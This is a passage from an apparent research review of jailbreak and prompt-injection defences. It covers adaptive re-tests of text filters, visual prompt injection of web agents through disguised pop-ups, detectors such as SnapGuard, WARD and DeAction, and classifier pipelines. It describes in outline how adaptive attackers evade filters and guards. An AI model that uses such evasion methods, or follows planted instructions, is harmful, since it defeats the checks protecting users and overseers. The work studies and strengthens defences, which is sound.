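| Defence on GPT-4o | IDEATOR | Self-improving attacker | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 82.0% | 20.2 |
| AdaShield | 48.0% | 52.7% | 4.7 |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 42.7% | 49.2% | 6.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.1% | 54.2% | 13.0 |
| LlavaGuard | 49.6% | 64.2% | 14.5 |

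Three of the defences stopped more than a third of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence, and LlavaGuard stopped a little over a fifth. The test may understate LlavaGuard's performance, since its developers built it to assess images and the test used it to filter answers. About half or more of all attempts still got past each defence. In *MMJ-Bench*, fixed attacks from the same collection succeeded against AdaShield only 2.0% or 3.5% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models were different, but most of the gap probably comes from the attacker. Without any defence, the fixed attacks of MM-SafetyBench succeeded on GPT-4o only 10.1% of the time.

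The new attacker's lead over IDEATOR is less impressive because most of it came from four of MM-SafetyBench's 13 categories: legal opinions, financial advice, health advice and government decisions. These categories make up a third of the requests, and many answers in them would do less harm than instructions for violence or fraud. Against AdaShield, the whole lead came from these four categories, and IDEATOR had two more successes than the new attacker in the other nine combined. Against the other three defences, the four categories account for between 57% and 68% of the lead. IDEATOR did better against Llama Guard 4 on malware, physical harm and privacy.

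Cui and colleagues used an attacker trained on undefended GPT-4o against all four defences, without retuning it for any of them. The attacker could still react to the model's replies during an attack, which made the test partly adaptive. Its margin over IDEATOR was smaller with each of the four defences than with none, which suggests that some of what it had learned applied only to the undefended model. An attacker trained against AdaShield itself might regain some of that margin. The success rates in the table are therefore better read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve than as an estimate of how much each defence can withstand.

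The study gives no false-alarm rates for the four defences, so a provider can't choose between them on these results alone.

### What fixed tests can settle

If a defence fails a fixed test of published attacks, a provider has no reason to deploy it, because anyone can copy those attacks. Passing such a test is also useful evidence, because many attackers only copy published attacks. The *MMJ-Bench* results are good evidence that AdaShield would stop most people who try that benchmark's attacks on the models it covers, and CARE's results support a similar conclusion.

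Fixed tests can't establish how a defence would perform once attackers learn from its responses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes the same limit for text models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) retested twelve defences for text and found that the difference can be very large. T-VSS shows that this is also true for images. The published results for CARE and VALD don't indicate whether they are much sturdier than T-VSS or no better.

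Testing a defence against more attacks that ignore it doesn't show how well it resists attacks designed with it in mind. T-VSS also did better than its rivals against six further attacks that ignored the defence, but its accuracy on ViT-B/16 still collapsed in the defence-aware test. For CARE, the most useful next experiment would be to prepare the attacks with the correction switched on, using the same pixel limits, and to report the results beside the existing ones and the refusal rate on OR-Bench.

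## Twelve published defences tested again by stronger attackers

T-VSS failed in a way researchers had already seen many times in image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied ten methods for detecting altered pictures. One caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hiding the signal that shows an attacker how to change each pixel. Its attacks got past six of these completely and one partly. Developers then began to test their defences against attacks designed to beat them, but these adaptive tests were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial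 Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive test.

Nasr and colleagues, whose group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same for language models. They released their paper in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They retested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The new attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

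Two of the twelve defences protect against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material to redirect a model working for someone else.

### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences change the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds wording chosen to make the model refuse. Like a system prompt, all three fail if the model ignores them.

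Training defences change the model itself. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train it to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Circuit Breakers trains it to disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers.

The four filters in the study were PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from the company Protect AI.

The last kind of defence relies on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text rather than the user. This check assumes the attacker doesn't know about the dummy request.

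Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with gradient descent, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and human testers. They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar to do tasks for a user. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action. The fixed attack was the benchmark's own hand-written injection, and the adaptive attack was the automated search, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

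The results in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Harmless tasks completed | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
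| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |

On other benchmarks, the attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do the attacker's task instead of the assigned one, with more than 80% accuracy.

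PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Three of the defences were barely better than no defence, even against the fixed attack.

The results also depended heavily on the model behind the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested each of the seven add-on defences with four models, and the adaptive attack reached a 90% success rate in 14 of the 28 combinations. None of these 14 involved GPT-5 Mini, on which success ranged from 47% to 81%. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini without any defence, so some of the resistance came from the model itself. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

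### Where a 1% success rate came from

Testing the two prompting defences on AgentDojo with only a fixed attack would have made them look far stronger than they were. With Meta SecAlign as the underlying model, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against prompt sandwiching, while the adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time against both.

Neither prompt contributed much to the low figures. Meta SecAlign's makers had trained it to resist injections of that sort, so the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even with no added prompt. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lacks that training, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so a useless defence would also have scored 0%.

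Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, for people to write injections by hand against five of the defences. In every challenge, at least one participant succeeded. The automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded in all 29.

That comparison favours the human attackers, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and one success was enough. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than it. Still, the result gives some support to Tramèr and colleagues, who had argued that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated because each defence needs its own attack. An automated test that fails to break a defence is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems.

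### Do real attackers have such resources?

Few real attackers would have all the advantages that Nasr and colleagues gave theirs. The automated search could make 800 attempts per scenario and, when attacking a filter, could see its confidence score. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that real attackers pay for each query and that repeated suspicious queries may expose them.

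In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should aim to make attacks take more effort than realistic attackers can manage, instead of seeking perfect robustness. Computer security has long rated systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break them. If one model gives a harmful answer on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, a success rate measured over ten attempts is the same for both, although the second model takes ten times the effort to break.

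Nasr and colleagues reply that evaluators should try as hard as they can to break a defence, because no experiment can prove that a defence is secure. They accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defence robust just because it stopped a fixed set of attacks.

Their data also show that attackers can often succeed without knowing how a defence works. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 95% for one who knew exactly how it worked. The competition's organisers did not tell participants which defence, if any, they faced. Expertise is also becoming easier to obtain. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON.

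Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 tries, well below the budget of 800. On Gemini, the median successful search needed at most 46 tries, whichever defence was in place. PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46, an increase that would hardly deter an attacker. These medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they understate the effort that the better defences impose.

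The defences could slow people down much more. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the participants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. The comparison is rough because the participants' skill and persistence varied, but a provider that bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests could benefit from such a difference. An attacker who can download the defence and practise on a private copy would avoid the risk of a ban while practising.

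A weaker attacker gets much worse results. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that didn't know which defence it faced, learned only whether each attempt had worked, and had six rounds to improve each injection. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI. The fixed attack had succeeded 0% of the time against PIGuard and 7.2% against Protect AI, so fixed tests were still misleading, though less so than in the earlier study. Both filters again reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, this time by between a quarter and a half.

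Ma and colleagues describe the attacker in the earlier study, by Nasr and colleagues, as having access to model weights. That is true of only part of the study. Nasr and colleagues used gradient descent, which requires the weights, on just one defence, and several of their targets were closed models. The two studies differ more in how much feedback the attacker received and how long it could search than in access to weights.

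Averages also hide how much the risk depends on what the user asked for. PIGuard let through 17.3% of the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* when the user had specified the task completely, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked. An injection in such a document doesn't have to look like an outsider's instruction, because the document is supposed to contain instructions.

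### When a higher cost protects

Ehghaghi and colleagues are right that the amount of computation an attack needs matters, but their measurements show how hard it is to increase. An attacker will use the working method that needs the least computation, so a defence has to make every method need a lot. The researchers compared a small Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training, and measured the computation needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests. The extra training increased this by 43% for PAIR, an adaptive attack that rewrites its request after each refusal, but by only 16% for the attack that needed the least computation, which uses ready-made templates. A gradient-based attack that had never reached 50% success on the original model within its computation limit did reach it on the version with extra training.

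The comparison with a work factor has another weakness. Someone who breaks one encryption key must start again on the next, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak can reuse and share it until the provider blocks it. The effort per harmful answer may then be tiny, even if the search took a lot of work. An injection planted on a web page can likewise reach every agent that reads the page.

The cost of finding a jailbreak that works on many requests is therefore a useful measure. The research organisation FAR.AI measured it in July 2026 for requests about cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of these areas. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude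 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A provider whose model costs $58 to break has plainly neglected defences that its competitors already use. But the study excluded attacks that adapt to the target, so it doesn't show what a determined attacker would have to spend on the two models that withstood its attacks. Expertise alone made a large difference on the other two models. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 combinations put together by experts. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500.

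A provider could report the effort an attack needs as well as its success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes measuring this effort as the predicted number of attempts needed to succeed on a given share of harmful requests. A provider can estimate that number from a small number of attempts, but the estimate applies to only one attack, and a better attack would need a new estimate.

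### Defences that the study left out

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so the twelve defences do not represent every available type. In most of their scenarios, a planted instruction could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. They note that these designs suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

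Ma and colleagues tested four defences that limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise an attack. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the adaptive attacker's success rate at 11% or less for every type of user task. Progent and ROPE reduced completion of harmless tasks by at most seven percentage points, while DRIFT reduced it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. The attacker had a small budget, and a stronger one might do better, but these results suggest that a defence lasts longer if it doesn't have to tell harmful text from harmless text.

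### What applies to images

All twelve defences protect models that read text, and none of the tests used an image. The lesson about testing still applies to VLMs, because it first came from work on image classifiers.

Some of the reasons these defences failed probably also apply to defences for vision-language models. A filter is a neural network that an attacker can mislead, whether the filter reads text, like PromptGuard, or images, like LlavaGuard. AdaShield has the same weakness as the prompting defences, and Cui and colleagues' self-improving attacker got past it about half the time.

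The percentages don't carry over to VLM jailbreaks, because ten of the twelve defences deal with prompt injection, where a successful attack usually means that an agent took an unwanted action. A VLM may resist injections well but jailbreaks badly, or the reverse. The closest multimodal equivalent is an agent that operates websites from screenshots, where the planted text is part of the image.

Images could make an attacker's work easier or harder. Gradient attacks work much better on images than on text, because pixels can change by tiny amounts while an attack on text has to jump from one token to another. Nasr and colleagues call their own automated attacks less reliable than the standard ones for images, so an open-weight VLM may be easier to break than their figures for text suggest. An attacker has no gradients for a closed VLM. The obvious substitute is to optimise images against open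 models, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that such images transfer poorly. People can't adjust thousands of pixels by hand, although they can easily write words on a picture.

Of the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the one that held up best trained the classifier on new attacks generated throughout training. The classifier still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly. Nasr and colleagues think the training defences for text failed partly because they used a fixed set of examples. Robust CLIP generates its altered pictures during training, so its protection is more likely to last than that of a defence trained on a fixed set, at least against pixel changes of the size it trained on.

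## Defences for web agents that read screenshots

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book the cheapest hotel room in a town. The agent's software opens a browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to a VLM with the request. The VLM answers with one action, such as a click or some text to type. The software carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and asks for the next step. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write each choice as

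*a<sub>t</sub>* = π(*p*, *h<sub>t</sub>*, *x<sub>t</sub>*),

where π is the model, *p* the system prompt and the user's request, *h<sub>t</sub>* the record of earlier steps and *x<sub>t</sub>* the current screenshot.

A computer-use agent sees only the screenshot and gives the coordinates of a point to click. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, the point (500, 570) on a screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels is pixel (640, 456). A browser-use agent also receives a numbered list of the buttons, links and fields in the page's code and picks one by its number.

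Anyone who can put an advertisement, a message or a pop-up on the page controls part of *x<sub>t</sub>*. Visual prompt injection uses that part to redirect the agent without needing altered pixels. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), agents clicked on planted pop-ups 86% of the time on average, although people would normally recognise and ignore them. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases on copies of five web platforms. On some platforms, its attacks deceived computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser-use agents up to 100% of the time. People would usually notice such an attack if they were watching the screen, but they use agents so that they don't have to watch.

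### Detectors, guards and prompts

A detector inspects the page before the agent acts on it. SnapGuard does this cheaply, without a large model. Its first check measures how varied the screenshot is. If *g* is how sharply the brightness changes at a pixel, SnapGuard calculates

φ = mean(*g*²) − (mean *g*)²

over all pixels and raises an alarm when φ is below 4,450. Suppose a tenth of the pixels lie on sharp edges with *g* = 200 and the rest are flat. Then φ = 4,000 − 400 = 3,600, and the page fails. If a fifth of the pixels lie on such edges, φ = 8,000 − 1,600 = 6,400, and it passes. Du and colleagues chose this measure because the malicious pages they studied looked unusually smooth. A second check extracts the writing from the screenshot and searches it for phrases that urge the reader to act.

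In its developers' tests, SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of attacks across eight types and took 1.8 seconds per image. It raised false alarms on 4% of harmless images with embedded text and 14% of harmless screenshots. Du and colleagues tested its robustness by adding random noise to the images, which resembles a poor display more than a deliberate attack.

WARD is a small VLM that detects attacks by reading the screenshot, the page's code and the user's task. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026, *WARD*) trained it on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. It caught every attack in four outside benchmarks and raised false alarms on about 0.3% of steps in ordinary web tasks. They also trained it over several rounds against an attacker that learned from its own failures. When that attacker had up to ten attempts per sample on new sites, it got past the final versions of WARD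 on only 3% to 6% of samples.

An action guard checks whether the user's task calls for the action the agent is about to take. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard called DeAction, which starts with a quick check that approves obviously relevant actions. For the rest, a language model looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences and compares them with the task. If DeAction blocks the action, it explains why, and the agent can propose another. DeAction reduced attack success from 60% to 6% on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 42% to 4% on OpenAI's computer-use agent. It took up about 7 of the 28 seconds in each step.

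A guard that checks whether an agent's actions are relevant doesn't, in principle, have to recognise an attack, since an irrelevant action is suspicious whatever prompted it. But DeAction judges relevance partly from the same screenshot that misled the agent, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that well-disguised instructions can deceive it.

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Warning the agent to ignore pop-ups or planted instructions helped little in either the 2024 pop-up study or *VPI-Bench*. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) instead gave the agent a few worked examples, each with a screenshot, an analysis of any risks in it and a safe next action. The agent then wrote a similar analysis before choosing its action. On GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%, while an explicit instruction to ignore pop-ups reduced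 it by less than a tenth. However, the examples covered the same kinds of attack as the test.

### An attacker with ten tries

Of these defences, only WARD was published with a test against an attacker who adapted to it. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested all of them this way in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using a benchmark they call AdaptiveVPI. It is the visual counterpart of the adaptive re-tests of text defences.

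The benchmark has 360 pages, 180 for each type of agent. Each page shows a screenshot of a real website with a pop-up over it. The 180 pages cover every combination of ten websites, six pop-ups and three attack goals, which are to make the agent download a file, type into a fake sign-in form or grant a permission. The pop-ups look like ordinary website notices, and the button's harmful destination appears only in the page's code. Earlier benchmarks mostly stated the malicious task openly on the screen.

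The fixed attacker uses the default page. The adaptive attacker knows what information the defence receives and how it decides, but cannot access its parameters. After each failure, a language model uses feedback from the defence to revise the pop-up's wording and the look of the page. The attacker has at most ten tries per page, including one with the default version. The researchers then run the chosen page three more times and count only those runs, so a single lucky try cannot inflate the result.

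They measured three stages of harm. Diversion means that the agent reached the attacker's page. Engagement means that it clicked, typed or otherwise interacted there. Compromise means that it did what the attacker wanted before any alarm was raised. For sign-in and permission attacks, an agent counted at one stage is also counted at every earlier stage. Download attacks need no second page and count only towards compromise, so the compromise rate can exceed the engagement rate.

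Recording the stages separately also shows when an attack failed for reasons other than the defence. Without any defence, the browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every sign-in and permission run but did nothing there in 15.3% of them. The figure was the same with three of the detectors, none of which raised an alarm.

### Open, disguised and adaptive attacks

The table gives compromise rates for the main defences. The "open" columns come from a side test in which Zhang and colleagues used VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the malicious task. For computer-use agents, that test covered only downloads.

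| Defence | Browser-use: open | Disguised, fixed | Disguised, adaptive | Computer-use: open | Disguised, fixed | Disguised, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | not run | 82.7% | 92.0% | not run |
| WARD, larger version | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
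| Warning from VPI-Bench | 35.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% | 67.3% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| In-context examples | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | – | 81.4% | 92.0% | – | 78.2% | 91.9% |

The paper's main finding is that adaptive attacks succeed about 92% of the time on average. The fixed pages already succeeded about 80% of the time, because most of the defences did nothing against them. These averages cover 11 defence configurations for browser-use agents and 10 for computer-use agents. Adaptation made a large difference in only four cases: SnapGuard on both types of agent, and DeAction and the in-context examples on computer-use agents. These three defences account for 84% of the rise in the average for computer-use agents.

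Some of the remaining rise probably came from the search finding more persuasive pages, not from evading defences. On browser-use agents, three detectors had raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so the search had none to avoid, yet the compromise rate still rose from 89.3% to between 94.3% and 95.9%. Zhang and colleagues did not run the adaptive search against an undefended agent, which would have shown how much persuasion alone could add. If the rate there would also have reached about 95%, SnapGuard's 80.6% represents slightly more protection than it seems to.

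WARD stopped every openly malicious pop-up on browser-use agents but missed nearly all the disguised ones, even before anyone had adapted them. Cao and colleagues had tested WARD against an adaptive attacker, but a validator discarded any attempt that didn't qualify as a realistic malicious injection. A notice that looks ordinary and leads somewhere harmful may not have qualified, in which case WARD never trained on one. To keep false alarms low, the developers had also trained it on harmless notices in the same formats, including pop-ups and banners, so it had probably learned to let through the sort of page that AdaptiveVPI uses.

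An adaptive test covers only the attacks its attacker is permitted to try. WARD's attacker could reword its attacks as often as the budget allowed, but apparently had to keep them recognisable as attacks.

### Why some protection remained

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages for the wrong reason. Nearly all its alarms came from its check for visual variety. Screenshots for browser-use agents had uniform borders, which lowered the variety score φ enough on most pages to set off an alarm before the first click. On computer-use agents, SnapGuard usually raised the alarm later, when the agent reached the attacker's nearly empty sign-in or permission page. It stopped every sign-in and permission attack on these agents. Download attacks have no second page, and about 73% of them succeeded.

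Real phishing pages often copy a company's whole design, so even a fixed attack might have done better outside the benchmark. An attacker can change how plain a page looks without changing what it does. Once the attacker could adapt, engagement among computer-use agents rose from 0% to 83.3%.

DeAction and the in-context examples kept more of their protection, but only against certain goals. On browser-use agents protected by DeAction, adaptive attacks aimed at getting a permission granted succeeded 43.3% of the time. Going by the paper's other figures, the success rates were about 98% for sign-in attacks and 81% for downloads. Zhang and colleagues explain that DeAction rejects granting permissions more often than it rejects typing. Most tasks on a shopping or news site don't need a new permission, but signing in is an ordinary part of using the web.

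On computer-use agents, the in-context examples limited the success rate of adaptive sign-in attacks to 46.7%, because some of the examples showed an agent refusing to enter a password, but the rate across the other two goals works out at about 81%. The examples seem to have taught the agent to avoid particular actions more than to question the page that prompted them. They gave browser-use agents no protection, even against the fixed attack. The paper doesn't explain why. The two types of agent saw differently rendered pages, so the difference may not come from the agents.

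Zhang and colleagues also ran each agent with DeAction on harmless pages from the ten sites, half of them with a cookie banner. DeAction interrupted 5 of 60 runs on computer-use agents and 43 of 60 (72%) on browser-use agents. The latter is a high rate of disruption for a defence that prevented about a fifth of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on those agents.

A guard that checks every step can easily reach such a figure. If it wrongly blocks one harmless step in seven, and a task takes eight steps, the chance of at least one interruption is

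1 − (6/7)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 71%.

An attack may be over after two or three steps, which gives the same guard fewer chances to stop it.

None of the detectors raised a false alarm in the 60 runs. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the runs used only 20 different pages per type of agent. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 10% would raise no false alarms on 20 pages about one time in eight. The pages also included no harmless pop-ups resembling the attacks, which would have been a harder test for SnapGuard.

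### The same pages against other agents

The researchers tested whether an attacker needs access to the target. They took adaptive pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B, the small open model behind their agents, in at least two of three runs. They then showed these pages to agents built on Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, with the same defences and no further changes.

| Model behind the agent | Browser-use, with defences | Browser-use, without | Computer-use, with defences | Computer-use, without |
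|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 84.1% | 85.4% | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 94.7% | 96.6% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

The figures are averages over all the defences. The defences stopped almost none of the attacks, but the researchers had selected pages that already got past those same defences on Qwen. The test therefore shows whether a different agent would resist the pages, but not whether a page prepared against one defence would get past another.

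Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images seldom transfer between models. High transfer is much less surprising for pop-ups, because they work through their meaning, which any model that reads English will understand. Replacing the agent's vision encoder would therefore probably give little protection.

Even the failed attacks aren't clear evidence that Muse is resistant. One type of pop-up accounts for most of the gap between Muse and Gemma on computer-use agents. Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the pop-up's button, so the attack failed. A version of Muse that used a mouse more reliably might be easier to compromise.

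### Retraining the detector

Zhang and colleagues tried to defend against their new attack by fine-tuning the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. They then tested it on those attacks and on harmless pop-ups, which they made by replacing the attacks' wording with legitimate notices and removing the harmful destinations.

| Measure | Agent | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
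| Compromise, fixed attack | Browser-use | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| | Computer-use | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| False alarms, harmless versions of the pop-ups | Browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| | Computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms, harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | Browser-use | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| | Computer-use | 0.0% | 45.6% |

The fall to 0% is less impressive than it looks, because on browser-use agents the retrained version came fairly close to flagging every pop-up. Many websites show several notices in a single visit. If a task involves three harmless pop-ups and each has an independent 76.7% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one stops the agent is

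1 − (1 − 0.767)³ ≈ 99%.

If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in three checks is about 77% at the computer-use rate of 38.9%, and about 3% at the original rate of 1.1%. Few people would keep using an agent that stopped as often as it would at the higher rate, unless they could tell it to continue after each alarm. Even then, they might soon start approving everything.

More training data might reduce the false alarms, particularly if it included many harmless pop-ups with similar wording. But a detector that sees only the screenshot has a hard limit. Some legitimate sites display notices that look the same as an attacker's, and the only difference is where the button leads. For two identical screenshots,

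P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | harmless notice),

so every improvement in catching such an attack raises false alarms by the same amount. The detector would need other information, such as the destination of the link, to tell them apart.

The 0% was also measured on the fixed pages. The paper does not mention holding back any of them from the retraining, and the researchers did not run their adaptive search against the retrained detector. SnapGuard had limited attacks from the same fixed pages to a 15.9% success rate on browser-use agents, but the adaptive search raised the figure to 80.6%. The retrained WARD may be more robust, since it flags so many pop-ups that an attacker would have few options left, but the researchers would have needed ten more tries per page to find out.

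### Small agents, mock sites and larger products

The percentages come from tests of small open models on simple copies of websites. Qwen3-VL-8B is far smaller than the models behind leading commercial agents. Without a defence, attacks on it succeeded on about nine in ten of the fixed pages, so the defences had to provide nearly all the protection. Each site was a static screenshot with one user task. The sign-in measure counted any text typed into the form, whether or not it was a real password. But the attacker was also Qwen3-VL-8B and had only ten tries, so a stronger attacker might have succeeded more often.

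Zhang and colleagues also had to rebuild some of the defences. DeAction used GPT-5.1 Instant as the guard in its live tests, and performed notably worse when a weaker model did the detailed analysis. AdaptiveVPI used Qwen3-VL-8B for the whole guard. It also ended each run at the first blocked action, which left out the exchange in which the agent corrects itself. In DeAction's own tests, 78% of flagged actions ended in an acceptable replacement, so many of its false alarms might only have delayed the user. AdaptiveVPI also rebuilt the in-context defence, giving four new examples to a much weaker model than GPT-4o. The results for these two rebuilt defences are the least reliable evidence about the originals. WARD and SnapGuard ran largely as published.

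Commercial products combine several of these defences. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, has detectors that scan web content and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. When a detector suspects an attack, it warns the model, which can consult the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026), attacks devised by professional red-teamers succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 without these safeguards and never with them. Against Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards, 0.3% succeeded. For the older Opus 4.5, the rate was 17.6% without safeguards and 16.7% with the detectors available in November 2025, so most of the progress since then came from better model training and newer safeguards.

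These results are much better than any in AdaptiveVPI, but the tests differ in almost every respect. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether the red-teamers tailored their attacks to the detectors and the classifier, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Nobody appears to have run AdaptiveVPI's search against Claude in Chrome or a competing product.

Repeated attempts also make attacks on large models more likely to succeed. According to figures VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Opus 5, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Some test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, because 200 independent attempts with a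 17.8% chance each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every scenario.

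## Classifier pipelines: one that resisted red-teamers and one defeated in stages

Claude in Chrome has separate checks on what the agent reads and what it does. Anthropic also guards its chat models with a pipeline of classifiers, and its tests of that pipeline are the strongest public evidence for layered filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which was meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

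The researchers aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than stop every harmful answer. Universal here means that a jailbreak works on the great majority of harmful requests in a subject. They reasoned that an amateur would need detailed help with many steps, so a jailbreak that produces one answer would be of little use.

### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content the classifiers should block and allow. The chemistry version allows content explaining the properties of household chemicals and blocks content about acquiring restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category and then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then produce more examples by translating, rephrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers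 learn to recognise disguised forbidden topics. An automated attacker adds more examples, and contractors supply harmless requests to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new data.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole request before the guarded model answers. It also blocks requests for answers in a code that cannot be understood without the request, because the output classifier reads only the answer and could not decode it.

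Because users see an answer as the model writes it, an output classifier that waited for the end would either delay the answer or act too late. So after each token it estimates the probability, *p<sub>t</sub>*, that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer when this passes a threshold. Because the system can't take back a stop, the highest score so far is what counts:

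*m<sub>t</sub>* = max(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>t</sub>*).

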